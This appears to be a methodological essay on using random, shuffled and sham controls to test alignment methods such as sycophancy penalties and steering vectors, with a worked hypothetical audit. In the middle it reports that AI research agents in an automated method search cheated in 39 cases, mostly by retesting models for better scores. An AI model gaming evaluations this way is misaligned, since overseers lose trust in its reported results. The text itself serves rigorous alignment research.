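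To show that a penalty against sycophancy works, researchers can compare it with ordinary training and with an instruction telling the model to correct mistaken users. They should tune the instruction as much as they tuned the penalty.

If a paper says that its method works because it acts on a particular direction, it should also report results for random directions. It should still include the untreated model, because a method can beat its random copies on a test of effect size while making the model worse, as Drake and Eberstadt's subtracted persona vector did. If the paper says that the direction represents sycophancy, it should also report whether the model starts contradicting users who are right.

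A method with several parts needs a structureless control for each part that is credited with the gains. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) describes a method that uses a few neurons to detect prompts where tool misuse is likely, and steers the model only on those prompts. One control replaces the neurons with random ones, keeping the same number in each layer. Two others replace the steering direction, one with a random direction and one with a direction rebuilt from shuffled labels. A fourth steers the same number of prompts but shuffles the choice, so that the wrong ones are steered. The random-neuron control uses five or ten draws, but the shuffled choice of prompts uses only one.

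### Four published protocols

| Protocol | Claim it tests | Main controls | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerCheck, by Luo and colleagues | A steering effect is specific to its direction | Random and shuffled directions at equal KL divergence | 320 draws per family |
| Evidence standard by Eftekharizadeh | A model's explanation uses what caused its answer | A different control for each step of the argument | Three seeds |
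| Randomized models, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | A finding reflects something the network learned | Random weights, rotated activations, shuffled labels | About 20 draws |
| SAE checklist by Korznikov and colleagues | An SAE's scores show that it found meaningful features | Three partly random SAEs | Several seeds where feasible |

SteerCheck has six steps:

1. Choose the neutral prompts, the number of tokens and the target KL divergence in advance.
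2. Set the strength of every vector, real or random, on those prompts alone.
3. Record each control's cosine with the real vector and plot its effect against it.
4. For shuffled controls, also report how much of the real direction they retain.
5. Test separately whether the score moved, whether it moved more than with the controls, whether the opposite vector reverses it, and whether accuracy improved.
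6. Before concluding that a vector failed, plant directions of known similarity to the real one and find out which of them the test can detect.

Luo and colleagues require steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 for a positive claim, and steps 4 and 6 for a negative one.

Eftekharizadeh chooses the control to fit the argument a paper makes. If a few components seem to carry an effect, the control uses other components that matter equally for text in general. If copying activations from one run into another changes the output, the control copies activations that carry a different cause. Any copied activation may have some effect, so only the difference between the two copies' effects counts as evidence. Researchers must also choose where to intervene without looking at the outcome, and evaluate each finished design on the test data only once.

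Under each protocol, a control should go through the same procedure as the real method. Luo et al. and Eftekharizadeh both fix their main choices before seeing test results and treat a failure as "not established" rather than as proof of no effect.

Eftekharizadeh and SteerCheck disagree about shuffled labels. Eftekharizadeh rejected a direction that had beaten covariance-matched noise because shuffled directions reproduced most of its effect. SteerCheck lists shuffled controls as optional because they can contain much of the real direction, although the sycophancy audit required the vector to beat them. Step 3 provides a way to settle this. If only close copies of the real direction match its effect, the match is weak evidence against the claim about content. If shuffled directions with low cosines to the real one also match its effect, the claim is doubtful.

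Papers also disagree on whether to give a single verdict. SteerCheck combines its tests into one pass or fail, whereas Korznikov and colleagues advise reading the gap on each metric separately. A single verdict makes a bad result harder to explain away, but the gaps are more informative, and a paper can easily report both.

Randomized networks are not useful controls for most alignment methods, because a language model with random weights can't write an answer coherent enough to grade for sycophancy.

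### When the method came out of a search

A researcher who tries many methods and reports the best one will partly be reporting luck. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest-scoring method will appear about 8 points better than it is.

*Phantom Evidence* (2026) recommends running a negative control through the whole analysis, including its selection rules and data splits. If a real effect produces a certain result 90% of the time and a useless method produces it 1% of the time, the result favours a real effect by 90 to 1. But if the researcher picks the best of 20 independent attempts, a useless method produces that result 18% of the time, and the ratio falls to about 5 to 1.

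*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a search on this scale, run by AI agents as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. For each of ten failures, such as deception or sycophancy, five agents proposed training methods for up to 48 hours. Each method trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all, and the reported score for a failure is the best of roughly 150.

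The study compared the winning methods with the untrained models and with 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers. It also used benchmarks the agents never saw, automated multi-turn audits, larger models, and checks on general ability. In further searches, it barred the agents from using certain techniques. It does not report a random, shuffled or sham version of any winning method.

The main claim, that the methods reduce the failures, doesn't need one of these controls. The hidden benchmarks guard against lucky scores, because a method that won by luck is unlikely to be lucky again on new questions. The top method for each failure beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. Without hidden benchmarks, a method can win by doing well only on the benchmark used to select it. In a search against a single benchmark, the winner closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score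 on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others that measured the same failure.

Luck evidently played some part in the rankings. Of 39 confirmed cases of cheating, 26 consisted of retesting the same model in the hope of a better score. The researchers also audited four methods against deception from different places in the ranking, using a scale on which lower is safer and the untrained model scored 7.5. The winner scored 5.7 and a method near the middle scored 5.4. These two scores are too close to separate, so the top half of the ranking may have reflected little real improvement.

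A structureless control would help test the study's claims about why its methods work. The best method against sycophancy, which trained the model to imitate a copy of itself steered away from sycophancy, closed 26.4% of the gap. The best method from a search that allowed such imitation but not steering closed 18.7%. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to steering, but each figure comes from one search. Steering the copy in random directions would test this explanation directly.

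That test would add about 13% to the training compute. The original search used about 75 GPU-hours of training per failure (150 methods at half an hour each), and 19 random versions of the winner would add 9.5 hours. Because the agents tuned the other settings to suit the real direction, each random version should get as many attempts at choosing the layer and strength as the real direction had.

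The strictest control would repeat the whole search while the software secretly scrambled every method's labels or directions before training. The paper would then compare the best real method with the best scrambled one. Nineteen such searches would take nineteen times as much work as the original, so it is more realistic to run one or two and report them as a rough comparison.

### A full audit of an imaginary penalty

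Suppose a company fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter chat model on its customer-support conversations. The conversations teach the model about the products, but the staff in them often agree with customers who are wrong. The model agrees with mistaken users on 10% of test questions before fine-tuning and 40% afterwards. Researchers use paired examples to find a direction for this behaviour, then penalise movement along it. They say the penalty works because the direction represents sycophancy.

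| Arm | Training runs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5 | Baseline |
| Real penalty | 5 | The method |
| Random penalties | 19 | Structureless control |
| KL penalty | 5 | Simple rival |
| Penalty on a direction for French | 3 | Positive control |
| Pilot runs | 6 | Choosing the strengths |

Every random run uses a new direction and a new training seed. The researchers choose random directions along which ordinary fine-tuning moves the activations about as far as it does along the real direction, so that the penalty has something to restrain. They also report each random direction's cosine similarity with the real one.

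The researchers choose the strength using pilot runs with random directions and the KL penalty, at three strengths each. They pick the greatest strength at which the model still learns the product facts in the normal time. They don't look at sycophancy when choosing, so the choice can't favour the real penalty.

Each run makes two passes through the data and saves checkpoints regularly. To compare runs that have learned equally well, the main comparison uses each run's first checkpoint that answers 80% of the product questions correctly. A random run that never reaches 80% counts as having beaten the real penalty, so an overly harsh control can't help the method pass. A second comparison at the end of training shows whether the sycophancy comes back.

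For the positive control, every arm's training data include some French replies to English questions, and one arm penalises a direction for French. Replying in French should be an easy habit to block. If the French penalty doesn't reduce it more than the random penalties do, the audit is probably too weak to detect a good method.

The researchers also check for side effects by measuring mathematics, refusals of harmful requests, answers to harmless ones, and agreement with users who are right. For each, they have to rule out a drop of more than 5 points, which is stricter than finding no significant drop. The ability checks in the automated search rejected a method only if its confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's, so drops of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. With accuracy near 80%, about 800 questions per arm give a harmless method a good chance of passing the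 5-point rule.

The researchers write down the decision rule before the first run with the real penalty:

- *The penalty works* if the average over its five runs is at least 10 points below no penalty and also below the KL penalty, with no side effect over the limit.
- *The direction matters* if the first real run shows less sycophancy than all 19 random runs, which gives p = 1/20 = 0.05. The average of five runs would be less noisy than the single runs it competes with, so it doesn't count here.
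- *The direction represents sycophancy* if, in addition, agreement with users who are right stays within its limit, and blind graders find the same improvement in free text.

At three GPU-hours per run for training and testing, the 43 runs take 129 GPU-hours, which would cost $387 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. The first two arms alone would cost $90.

The table shows four possible audit results. All figures are invented percentages. The KL penalty leaves sycophancy at 25% in each case, and the original agreement with users who are right is 96%.

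| Outcome | No penalty | Real penalty | Random penalties: average (range) | Agreement with users who are right | French penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 15 | 37 (31–43) | 95 | Works |
| B | 40 | 15 | 17 (11–24) | 95 | Works |
| C | 40 | 15 | 37 (31–43) | 71 | Works |
| D | 40 | 38 | 37 (31–43) | 96 | Fails |

In outcome A, 22 of the 25 points are content-specific and the model still agrees with people who are right. If the free-text grades show the same pattern, the researchers can make all three claims.

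Outcome B supports only the claim that the penalty works, because only 2 of the 25 points depend on the direction. The company can still use the penalty, since it beats the KL penalty. Slower learning can't explain the improvement, because all the models had learned the same amount. The paper should recommend penalising movement in general, which doesn't require collecting paired examples.

In outcome C the direction matters as much as in A, but it apparently represents agreement of any kind. The model now contradicts many customers who are right. A test with only mistaken customers would have shown the same success as in A.

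Outcome D is inconclusive. The real penalty had no effect, but neither did the French penalty, which should have worked, so the strength may have been too low. If the French penalty had worked, the real penalty's failure would be good evidence against the method for this model, layer and strength.

### A version for small budgets

A student with one GPU could run the model once without a penalty, once with the real one and four times with random ones. The six runs take 18 GPU-hours. The smallest possible p-value is 1/5, so these runs can't establish that the direction matters. They are better at detecting a direction that doesn't matter, because if the real direction is no better than a random one, at least one of the four random runs will do as well 80% of the time.

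Several of the other checks need no extra training. The student can try a prompt as a simple baseline, test the finished models on users who are right, and measure how far ordinary fine-tuning moves the activations along the random directions. If the real penalty reduces sycophancy more than all four random penalties do, the paper can report that result and leave the explanation open.

For steering, twenty draws are affordable in most projects.

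### How many papers report such controls

There seems to be no published count of how many alignment papers include a random or shuffled control. The closest figures are about related practices. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found that none contained a test that could have falsified its causal claim, though three had a partial sensitivity analysis. They chose the papers deliberately, so the figures don't estimate how common the problem is. Two people then rated 30 papers, but only from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would often not mention a random control.

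*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) found that none of ten papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. It also sets out a plan to rate at least 30 alignment papers on five such markers. Adding a marker for structureless controls would be useful.

Reviewers of the field note that papers often omit these controls, but they don't measure how often. *Understanding AI from the Inside* includes random activations among the baselines that many interpretability papers lack. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) list failing to test against random models and scrambled labels as a common pitfall.

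The checklist that authors complete for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has no question about baselines or controls. Its 16 questions, which Korznikov and colleagues reprint with their answers, cover topics such as error bars, computing resources, licences and ethics. The closest it comes to covering selection is a guideline to disclose whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments, for instance on failed attempts.

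One more question would be enough: if the paper credits a gain to a particular component, does it report the result with that component's content randomized at equal dose? Authors who make no such claim could answer "not applicable". Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and a "yes" here would be weak evidence that the control was good. The answer should therefore include the number of random draws and how the researchers matched the dose.

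### Objections

**The compute needed for controls depends on the method.** *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that shuffled labels or rotated activations often need only one pass through the model. Controls that require training take longer. An SAE of the size that Korznikov and colleagues used trains in about 12 hours on one A100 GPU, so adding their three baselines raises the total from 12 to 48 hours, and using three seeds for everything raises it to 144. For a large reinforcement-learning run, training 19 random copies is not feasible. The researchers can run the controls on a smaller model and say so, or they can claim only that the method works.

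**Controls can be so weak that any method beats them.** Many existing controls have this problem, including random latents that are almost never active and random subspaces that the model hardly uses. A paper can show that its control had an effect by reporting the control's dose and its results next to those of the untreated model. The same table will also show whether the control damaged the model.

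**A strong control can contain the method it is meant to test.** Shuffled directions can be near copies of the real one, so researchers should measure the content-specific gain against a control that doesn't resemble the method. A KL penalty relies on the original model's good behaviour, but it is still a fair comparison because it takes fewer resources and anyone can use it.

A structureless control can be worth running even when only usefulness matters. Someone who needs a safer model this month can reasonably ignore why a method helps, and a paper that claims only "it works" isn't required to include a structureless arm. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false discoveries if it has no null or measure of uncertainty. The reason for an improvement can also matter in practice. If a penalty helps only by slowing learning, stopping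 early would do the same with less compute, and the benefit may disappear when somebody trains for longer. The control would also save the company in outcome B the work of finding a new direction for every model.

The same paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. That seems right, as long as the abstract doesn't present the hypothesis as a finding.
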